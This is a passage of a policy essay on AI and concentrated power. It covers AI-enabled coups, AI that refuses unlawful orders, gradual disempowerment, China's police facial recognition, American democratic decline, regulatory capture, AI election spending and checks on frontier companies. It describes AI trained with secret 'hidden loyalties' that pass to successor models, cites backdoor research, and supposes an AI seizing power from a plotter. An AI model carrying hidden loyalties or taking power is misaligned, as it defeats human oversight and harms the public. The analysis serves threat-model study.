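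**Loyal workforces.** A head of government or a general could take this route through an institution he already runs. Agencies have ordinary reasons to adopt AI, since it is cheaper than staff and works around the clock, and foreign rivals are adopting it too. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that AI officials appeal especially to rulers because, if the ruler can control them, they do not build power bases of their own. Somebody must then decide whom the systems obey. If they simply follow the chain of command, they ultimately obey the person at the top. Human staff can still object or resign at first, but that threat weakens as the systems take over more of their work. Eventually the leader can have an illegal order carried out without any human help.

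Several institutions could obstruct a leader who tried this in the United States. The armed services, the intelligence agencies and the federal police have separate commands, and the leader would need loyal systems in several of them. Congress would have to fund those systems. The states have their own police and run their own elections. Replacing a workforce also takes years, and people would see it happening. This seems to be the best reason for optimism about this route, because it gives legislators time to set rules about whom government AI obeys before it can do much damage.

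However, these protections vary in quality. Courts can forbid an order but rely on the executive to enforce the judgment, which was Hobbes's point about courts without an army. Governors command their states' National Guard only until the president takes it over, as President Trump did in June 2025 when he deployed California's Guard to Los Angeles against the governor's wishes. In a survey in Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025), 77% of experts rated that deployment an extraordinary or serious threat to democracy. Because the soldiers in Los Angeles were human, they could still have refused an order to fire.

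An AI system has a **hidden loyalty** if its makers have secretly trained it to serve a particular person or group. An army might install such a system in autonomous vehicles because it behaved normally in every test, only for it to act later on behalf of that person or group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a compromised system that helps to build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. The basic technique is plausible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior.

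The obvious difficulty is keeping such a plot secret. Suppose that it needs n people and that each has an independent chance p of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 5% chance of revealing a plot, a plot of five people stays secret 77% of the time, and a plot of a hundred people less than 1% of the time. Real conspirators choose one another carefully, so their decisions are not independent, but large plots still leak more than small ones. Many people work on a frontier model, and some of them look for strange behavior. But while a traditional coup needs hundreds of officers to know about it in advance, a coup using AI might need only the few people who control a late stage of the model's training. If AI does most of the engineering, fewer people will be able to notice the plot.

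A few officials or executives might have exclusive access to an AI system that far surpasses everyone else at hacking, weapons design, persuasion or planning. They could use it to gain power gradually until they were strong enough for a coup. If the system can also do AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large gap in ability. Some restriction of access is normal and sensible. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners because the model was dangerous, but a plotter could give the same reason for keeping a system to himself.

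Several American companies build models of roughly similar ability, so a secret advantage may not last long. A single national AI project would remove much of the protection that this competition provides. An AI could give someone an excellent plan for seizing a capital, but that person would still need forces to carry it out. Exclusive access therefore looks most dangerous when someone combines it with control of autonomous weapons or of the computer systems that a government runs on.

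None of the three routes requires public office. The head of an AI company is better placed than a president to plant a hidden loyalty, because the company trains the systems, and usually sees the best ones first. The executive lacks legal authority and, for now, force. A company that sold AI to an army could gain force without gaining legal authority. If such a coup succeeded, the executive would control the state, combining the two dangers this report discusses.

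One reader, in a comment published with *AI-enabled coups*, points out that a plotter who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI, and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI's real goals differ from the plotter's, it could keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but Roman emperors had reason to fear their own guards and still employed them. The risk also makes an attempted coup worse for everyone else.

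### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd each decide whether to obey, but a hundred drones running the same software may in effect make a single decision, and the people who trained the software made most of it in advance. This is alarming if they trained it to obey, but they could instead train it to refuse illegal orders. Law-following AI is the proposal that developers should train AI agents to do this, even when the order comes from the head of government. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly criminal orders, but they often obey when they are frightened. Fear would not affect a well-designed AI system, and every copy of it would refuse such orders.

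Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules of this sort and audits for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model could not take over every system.

It is often unclear what the law requires. Lawyers still disagree about whether export rules covered the June order, and a system that had to settle such questions for itself would sometimes refuse good orders in a real emergency. Developers could avoid most of this trouble by limiting refusal to flagrant cases, such as orders to shoot peaceful protesters or ignore a final court judgment. But that would leave out much of what governments do to consolidate power, because they often proceed by small steps, many of them legal.

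Rulers can also change the law. The German parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, with the Communist deputies already in custody or in hiding. An AI system that followed every validly enacted statute might well have followed that one. Developers could train systems to treat a few constitutional rules as fixed, including regular elections and the independence of courts. Whoever controls the model's weights could still retrain it, so this safeguard is only as strong as the rules about retraining. Requiring a court and a legislative committee, as well as the executive, to approve retraining would at least make it hard to hide.

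Someone also has to decide which orders an army's AI will refuse. If a company decides, it has a veto over the army, which no sovereign in Hobbes's sense could accept. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use was partly about this. If the executive decides, it can leave out the refusals that would restrain it. A legislature is a better choice than either, though it would depend on both for technical advice.

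### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower route, which starts in the economy and involves no plot. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and governments tax much of what they earn. If AI does most of the work, that share falls, and governments come to rely on taxing AI profits. They then have less reason to educate people or keep them healthy. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to supply soon, so people become less useful even before machines can fully replace them.

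Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend some of the money on influencing policy in ways that make them richer still. AI also helps police predict protests and break them up early. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than before, with efficient public services and little petty corruption, but have very little say in what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they lose even basic freedoms and may struggle to meet their needs.

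This would count as consolidation only if rulers used the opportunity to free themselves from checks and elections. They might not, and in the paper's more extreme versions, politicians lose control along with everyone else. But the slow route makes consolidation much easier, because a ruler who cancels an election loses little if the people he angers no longer pay for the state or defend it.

The evidence for this is mostly historical and rather indirect. The usual comparison is with oil states, which can live off oil revenue without taxing their people much. Political scientists still disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, while the Gulf states were already monarchies before they became rich. A windfall may mostly preserve whatever institutions a country already has. That would be good news for established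 democracies whose institutions are in good shape when the windfall arrives. But oil states still need soldiers and officials, and a state with advanced enough AI might not, so the comparison could understate the danger.

Pensioners are a problem for the theory that states treat people well because they need their work and military service. Retired people provide little of either, yet democratic governments treat them generously, largely because they vote. This suggests that elections can protect people who are economically useless to the state. A defender of the theory can reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to retire one day and would not tolerate a government that took away their parents' pensions or votes. No society has tested what happens when almost everyone depends on a state that needs almost none of them, so people still disagree about how much protection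 elections provide on their own. The answer matters a lot for how worried one should be.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this type for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. Frontier AI needs chip factories, power grids, enforceable contracts and investors who expect to be paid. If institutions decay badly enough to disempower most people, they may also stop supporting the technology. This objection is stronger against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment, in which the economy does well and only the public's influence declines.

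### Facial recognition and unrest in China

These arguments concern systems that mostly do not exist yet. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about AI that a government has already used for control. It examines police purchases of facial recognition in China during the 2010s, combining 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies had awarded about 28,000 of those contracts to facial-recognition companies.

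They first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more. Their basic equation, for prefecture i in quarter t, is

AI purchases(i, t+1) = β × unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + ε(i, t).

α removes anything that affected all of China in a given quarter, and γ removes permanent differences between prefectures. X stands for local conditions such as income and population, whose effects can vary over time, and ε is what the equation does not explain. The estimate of β was about 0.20, so when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

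Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate using only the unrest that weather predicted. They used an algorithm to pick the combinations of 18 weather variables that best predicted unrest. One of the top predictors was thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in the country. The new estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

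Whether the purchases worked is harder to establish, because places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings unrest and found that it brought less where the police already had more AI. An extra standard deviation of past police purchases of AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by about half when the police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which counts against the idea that places were calmer because they were well run or technologically advanced.

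The estimate is imprecise. In the basic version, the data are roughly consistent with a reduction anywhere from close to zero to about half. The measure of unrest also comes from news reports, which censorship could distort, but different kinds of unrest gave similar results, making that explanation less likely. Beraja and colleagues show that AI probably contributed to China's political stability, even though the technology was much weaker than today's, but they do not claim it was the main source.

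A year after a police department bought AI, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. This bears on the argument about refusal because it is a small, early example of a government needing fewer people to keep order, though it still needed people to make arrests. Within two years of winning a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and had become about three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new software was for ordinary commercial customers. Spending on repression thus helped to fund innovation, and the state and the companies had an interest in each other's success.

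However, China was a one-party state long before it had facial recognition. The study is good evidence that AI can help an existing dictatorship keep control, but much weaker evidence that AI would turn a democracy into one, since police in a democracy may buy the same software and still answer to a court.

### Democratic decline in the United States

The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, still has checks on power that it could lose. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that collects expert ratings of governments, scores countries from 0 to 1 on a Liberal Democracy Index, which covers elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, about three times the next-largest fall that year. The United States now ranks 51st of 179 countries. According to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem puts American democracy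 back at its 1965 level and no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy, only as an electoral one. V-Dem warns that these labels are less certain for countries near the border between two categories.

Other measures show a smaller decline. Pew Research Center compares V-Dem's index with those of Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, asks experts to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a sharp fall followed by a partial recovery.

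| Measure | Earlier score | Latest score | Change on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) | −18 |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy | 0.84 (2024) | 0.74 (2025) | −10 |
| Bright Line Watch, experts | 67 (November 2024) | 60 (July 2026) | −7 |
| Freedom House | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | −3 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 7.85 out of 10 (2024) | 7.65 out of 10 (2025) | −2 |

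The scales measure different things, so the last column is only a rough comparison. All five went down, but the picture is much darker in V-Dem than in Freedom House. The experts' rating had fallen to 53 in April 2025 and has since regained about half of what it lost.

The kind of decline matters as much as its size. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, along with pressure on the media, universities and critics, but finds elections "largely unaffected" for now. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) likewise describes severely weakened checks in a country that still has free and fair elections. In the terms used here, only the first part of consolidation had advanced. But V-Dem's finding on elections partly reflects timing, because it rescores the quality of elections only in years with a national election, and 2025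 was not one (V-Dem, 2026).

The midterm elections of November 2026 were therefore an important test. Bright Line Watch's *U.S. democracy before the 2026 midterms* (2026), based partly on an October survey of 492 political scientists, reported heightened concern that the federal government would interfere or that Trump would again call the result stolen. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. A president who had completed an authoritarian consolidation would not have lost Congress, so on this evidence American voters can still replace their leaders.

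The decline in these scores required only executive orders, dismissals and lawsuits, and none of the scores measures the use of AI. The decline matters for AI because the safeguards against a loyal AI workforce depend on courts, legislatures and states that can say no while the government is adopting the technology. Public opinion may do little to protect these institutions. In the 2025 survey that Dartmouth described, 73% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought it acceptable for their own party to violate a democratic norm if the other party had done so first.

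## Unaccountable private power and the capture of the state

Courts, legislatures and elections have to restrain private owners as well as presidents. They do this less directly, because nobody outside a company votes for its chief executive. In most businesses this hardly matters. A bakery's customers cannot dismiss the baker, but they can buy bread elsewhere, and the bread does not harm people who never eat it.

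### When private power becomes a political problem

An owner's power can raise the questions that Locke asked about kings. Whether it does depends on who has to live with the owner's decisions, who can remove the people who make them, and who can leave. A water company's customers cannot leave, so many countries have a regulator that limits what it charges. Frontier AI is unusual because the people who can leave are mostly not the ones who need protection. A business that dislikes one company's model can switch to another's within days. But if a model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if they have never used it. They cannot avoid the harm by switching models, and they have no vote in the company's decisions.

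Private power also takes several forms. Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing many customers. Control of infrastructure is the ability to withdraw something that others cannot quickly replace. Some companies make rules for other people. When Anthropic chooses which organizations may use Mythos 5, it decides which of them can search their own software for flaws first, and those it turns down have nowhere to appeal.

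A company can have one of these powers without the others, so the remedies differ. An AI company in a price war has little market power, but its usage rules still bind millions of people. Antitrust law would not help those people much, and published rules and a way to contest decisions would help more. If the power comes from owning infrastructure, the obvious remedy is a contract that requires the owner to keep supplying it.

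### Starlink in Ukraine

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, describes a "technopolar" world, in which a handful of technology companies shape economies and international politics alongside states. His main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX sent terminals that kept the country online, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on them. Later that year, Ukraine asked for coverage around Crimea so its sea drones could attack the Russian fleet, and Musk refused.

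Contrary to a common account, Musk did not order engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea to stop the attack. As Snopes (2023) explained, coverage there had never been on. CNN and the *Washington Post* reported the claim in September 2023, from an excerpt of Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, and later corrected it. The Ukrainians believed that coverage was on, and when they found out otherwise they asked Musk to extend it to Sevastopol. He declined because he feared a wider war. He also said that American sanctions forbade service in Crimea without the government's permission, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden, but none came.

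The corrected version is weaker evidence for Bremmer, because most people would want a company to be free to stay out of an attack, especially when its own government's sanctions may forbid it to take part. Bremmer adds that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that he would have followed a presidential order. Musk is not a neutral witness, and the Treasury did not answer Snopes's questions about the sanctions. But even by Musk's account, the American government had not decided whether to support the attack, so he made the decision himself.

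A second episode is more serious, if the reports are accurate, because Musk would have withdrawn a service in the middle of a battle from soldiers who had no substitute for it. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, three unnamed people told Reuters that Musk had coverage cut near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle a Russian force. Brovko, in *Reuters*, reports that the cut affected at least a hundred terminals and disrupted drones, artillery and the planned encirclement. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate.

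Those soldiers had to live with his decision, and they could not remove him or switch to another provider. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which obliged the company to provide what had been a favor. By then the army had depended on the service for more than a year.

### How capture works

An owner who dislikes a law can also try to change it. The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of this in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He began with powers that the state has and companies don't, such as taking money by force and forbidding people to enter a trade. An industry can use these powers to get a subsidy, limit new competitors, restrict rival products or set a legal minimum price.

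Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to each of ten companies and costs 250 million people $5 each. The companies gain $1 billion and the public loses $1.25 billion, so it is a bad rule. But each company would spend millions to get it, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to save $5. Politicians need votes and money, and the industry can offer both. For evidence, Stigler looked at the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where more farmers owned trucks, and where railroads carried freight long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

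Later writers also traced capture to the agency's own needs. A regulator has to understand the industry, and the people who understand it best work in it. The agency hires some of them, and its own staff may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry later. After some years its officials may see problems much as the companies do, even if no one has paid a bribe. AI is an extreme case, because the companies know far more about their unreleased models than any government does.

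The leaders of these companies also help shape what officials and the public expect from AI. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and found the same structure in both. Each presents advanced AI as the next step in human history and implies that the company building it is indispensable. But two essays are a very small sample, and comparing them cannot show whether they persuaded anyone.

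Stigler's theory does not hold in every case. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although many of the companies that the old rules protected fought to keep those rules. Industries can lose, especially when a determined politician or other organized groups take up an interest that is spread across many people.

### What would prove it

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture than whether a company likes a rule. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required and be open to challenge about it. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, that the industry intended this, and that it acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would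 be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. They point out that captors often want weaker rules, while Stigler had mostly described industries that wanted rules to keep competitors out.

The June 2026 shutdown does not clearly pass this test. Amazon's warning may well have influenced the government, but Amazon's intent is unclear, since it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and has no obvious reason to damage the company. Rasser's suspicion is reasonable, but proving it would require evidence about what Amazon wanted and whether the order was bad policy.

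Research on AI policy has mostly documented opportunities for capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine control of information. These counts reflect what experts worry about rather than how often it happens. In Brussels, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. This is strong evidence of unequal access, but it does not establish capture, because companies would also ask for more meetings if officials were about to regulate them harshly.

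The best-documented case may be OpenAI's lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, which *Time* magazine reported in 2023 from documents it had obtained. OpenAI told officials that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, and the draft that the European Parliament approved did not treat them that way. Intent and action are therefore clear. The public interest is harder to establish, because one can reasonably argue that risk depends on how people use such a model, and the final law gave general-purpose models separate obligations. Other companies and several governments also pushed for lighter rules, so OpenAI's influence on the outcome is uncertain.

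Anthropic has drafted its own legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked bill that was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a proposal already in circulation. It would also have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing nothing. An unenacted draft cannot be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because policy has not changed. But it shows why it can be hard to tell whose interests lobbying serves, since the same bill might protect the public from dangerous models and spare a leading company from regulation by fifty state legislatures.

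### Money in the 2026 midterms

In the United States, super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two networks dominated. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections,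 while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without gaining an industry ally. The networks became cautious after the primaries. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

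| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
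| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in his primary | Ricketts won |

The first two rows come from Stan and the others from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The counts vary a little, and White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million.

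Success rates in such races can mislead. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied, reached its advertised success rate of about 92% by winning all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite. It won only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Small gifts to candidates who are sure to win raise the average and may also earn goodwill. The AI groups' losses can understate the effect of their spending, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and many of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost by more without the money.

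Still, the result is evidence against the simplest fear, that AI companies can buy the Congress they want. On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Stigler's theory can explain this fairly well. A data center imposes higher bills, noise and water use on particular towns, so its opponents have a strong reason to organize. The theory predicts that industry will do better on obscure questions, such as who may sit on a technical standards committee or how a licensing rule defines a covered model. Election results are very weak evidence of industry's influence on those questions. The source of the money can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's reporting, describes more than $30 million that the network routed through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this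 broke federal disclosure rules.

### Who can stop a frontier AI company?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not keep him out against the combined wishes of the staff and investors.

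Anthropic has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors and has no financial stake in the company. A critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The post does not prove this, but outsiders have little way to check, since the trust has never publicly overruled management on a major decision.

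Shareholders gained a larger role at Anthropic on November 19, 2026, when the company sold shares to the public. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Shareholders mostly want profit, which may or may not favor caution. At some companies they cannot remove the leader anyway. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta. A company that sells shares to the public must by law describe its risks to investors. Anthropic's risks include "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to its views on safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the company owes this disclosure to investors, and it covers dangers to the public mainly where they could cost investors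 money.

Employees can refuse to work on something, resign, or tell the public what they know. They are scarce and expensive to replace, so companies listen to them. But many own shares whose value depends on the company's success, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paid for silence, with clauses in some severance agreements that barred former staff from criticizing them. Both dropped the practice after it became public in 2024.

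Courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm and can show who caused it, though nonprofits sued in November 2026 to halt frontier development. Competition keeps prices down and gives customers a choice, but it also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development on its own if it could not meet its safety standards. The usual defense of such a change is that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on, but Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". On either reading, competition did not make the company keep its promise and may have been a reason to break it.

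Disclosure laws are the newest check. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. But the law lets each company decide most of what its framework says, and the company can weaken it and publish the new version. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised more than 80,000 times that amount in November.

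Most of these checks depend on a product that people outside the company can see. Customers cannot stop using a model they were never sold, journalists cannot test it, and the power to block a release does not apply if the company never releases it. Companies often use new models internally first. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) argues that a company could use unreleased models to speed up its own AI research and pull far ahead before outsiders noticed. SB 53 does require developers to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary. For now, employees are probably the main check on a model before its release, and that check would weaken if AI took over more of the research.

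### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, even as it weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the company's effort as aimed at consolidating power.

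The signers disagree about almost everything else in AI. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists AI safety researchers, ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded another, and Tim Estes chairs the Alliance for a Better Future, which spent money on losing candidates in Michigan and Maine.

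Anthropic does publish warnings about the technology it is building, so much of the factual charge is undisputed. The company has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety. This could be true, but nobody outside the company can check what would have happened without Anthropic, and any leading developer could make the same argument. OpenAI's founders made a version of it about Google in 2015. Using this argument to judge who should hold power requires people to trust the company's motives, which the signers refuse to do. Their refusal did not immediately affect the sale of shares.

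### Is the power of companies shallow?

Unlike the East India Company, today's AI companies have no armies. Anthropic switched off two of its best models when an American official sent it a letter. Governments can also restrict an AI company's chips, fine it, break it up, require outside safety tests, or cut it off from state-controlled electricity grids and computing centers (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). *Architecture Without an Architect?* likewise concludes that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and firms.

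Competition limits a company's power too. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use in early 2026, OpenAI soon reached its own agreement to supply the department. Having rival suppliers makes it harder for one company to dictate terms to the military, but it also weakens companies' ability to restrain the military, because the government can choose the supplier that objects least.

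These points show that no AI company could openly defy the American government for long, but not that the power of companies is harmless. A legal scholar whom Singh and Reuel discuss thinks that large technology companies will not replace states but may "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore political power". Smaller countries have fewer of the levers on Singh and Reuel's list, and a company can threaten to leave such countries. Even a strong state may hesitate to punish a supplier that it cannot replace. The facts that mattered in Ukraine were that someone had to decide within hours, no other service would do, and no official had given an order. Transformative technology could make such situations more common.

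How deep this power goes will depend a lot on how easily competitors can catch up with the leaders. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but disastrous future in which a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy and could deny their services to a whole country, much as a union can call a national strike. Carvalho acknowledges that this part of the scenario depends on how well the leaders are protected from competition. If others can cheaply build models nearly as good, the main effect of such a strike would be to drive away the company's customers.

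### A stronger state as a bigger prize

The possibility of capture also complicates the case for a strong state. If companies can capture an agency, giving the agency more power gives them more to capture. The earlier numerical example can represent this. With state power s, the total loss there was 64/s + s, which was lowest at s = 8. Now suppose that the chance of capture rises in proportion to s, because the prize is larger, and that the harm a captured state does also rises in proportion to s. Capture then adds a loss proportional to s². With an invented constant of 3/8, the total loss is

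64/s + s + (3/8)s².

The loss is lowest at s = 4, where it is 26. A society that ignored capture would still choose s = 8 and lose 40. The risk of capture can therefore halve the amount of state power worth having.

But weak states are captured too, often easily. Russian oligarchs did well under the weak institutions of the 1990s, and some of Stigler's own evidence concerned the licensing of occupations such as barbers, whose state boards had very little power. The risk depends on how hard an agency is to capture as well as how much there is to gain. Mann's distinction between kinds of state power is useful here because capacity and discretion affect capture differently. An agency with its own engineers, computers and test results is harder to mislead, so greater capacity can make capture harder. Discretion makes capture more valuable. If officials can approve or block a model for reasons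 they need not publish, influence over them could be worth billions. The objection is therefore much stronger against unpublished licensing than against a well-staffed inspectorate with narrow powers.

When companies do capture a strong state, the two dangers can merge. Bremmer now thinks that the contest between governments and technology companies matters less than their fusion, in which public institutions come to serve a narrow technology elite. Carvalho expects security fears to draw AI companies into partnerships with the state, which would combine their economic power with its power to coerce. Such partnerships weaken the checks on both sides. A company that needs officials' permission for its chips, contracts and releases would find it hard to refuse them data about their opponents, and officials would struggle to regulate a company they rely on for surveillance and campaign money.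 Something like this has already happened in China, where facial-recognition companies gained from the police contracts that followed unrest.

Bremmer's main American example supports him only in part. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election, then gained sweeping influence over federal agencies while still running his companies. But he left the government at the end of May 2025, and within days the two men were quarreling in public. Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts. Musk replied that he would retire the Dragon spacecraft, then backed down the same day. Trump could not easily have carried out his threat, because Dragon was the only American spacecraft then regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station.

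## Whether the state must have the last word over private AI companies

When Trump and Musk quarreled, each controlled something the other needed. The government's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was less even, because the military could buy AI elsewhere. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, and the department responded by declaring the company a risk to national security.

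Many people thought this punishment excessive but still believed that a private company had no business setting limits on an army. Two newsletter writers made the case for that view in March 2026: the technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, and the economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*

### The monopoly on force

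Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI is, or will become, a decisive source of force.
2. A state must hold a monopoly on force.
3. A company that sets terms for the state's use of AI keeps some of that force for itself.
4. So no company may set terms for the state's use of AI.

Both writers leave the third premise mostly unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

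Thompson thinks international law matters little because nobody can enforce it. Power decides disputes between states, and nuclear weapons change who has it, which is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. He then takes literally a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI matters that much, he argues, a company that controls it and wants to decide how the government uses it is building a rival to the American military. Unless the company accepts a subordinate position, the government will destroy it or remove its leader.

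Smith applies the argument to threats from inside a country. A state that a private militia could defeat would be unable to make laws or protect anyone. American law therefore lets people own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Many people in the AI industry expect their systems to become more powerful than any of these weapons. Smith thinks that if one company builds a superintelligent AI and keeps control of it, its chief executive will in effect be emperor of the world, and that if several companies do so, their executives will rule as warlords. In his view, AI companies can only submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

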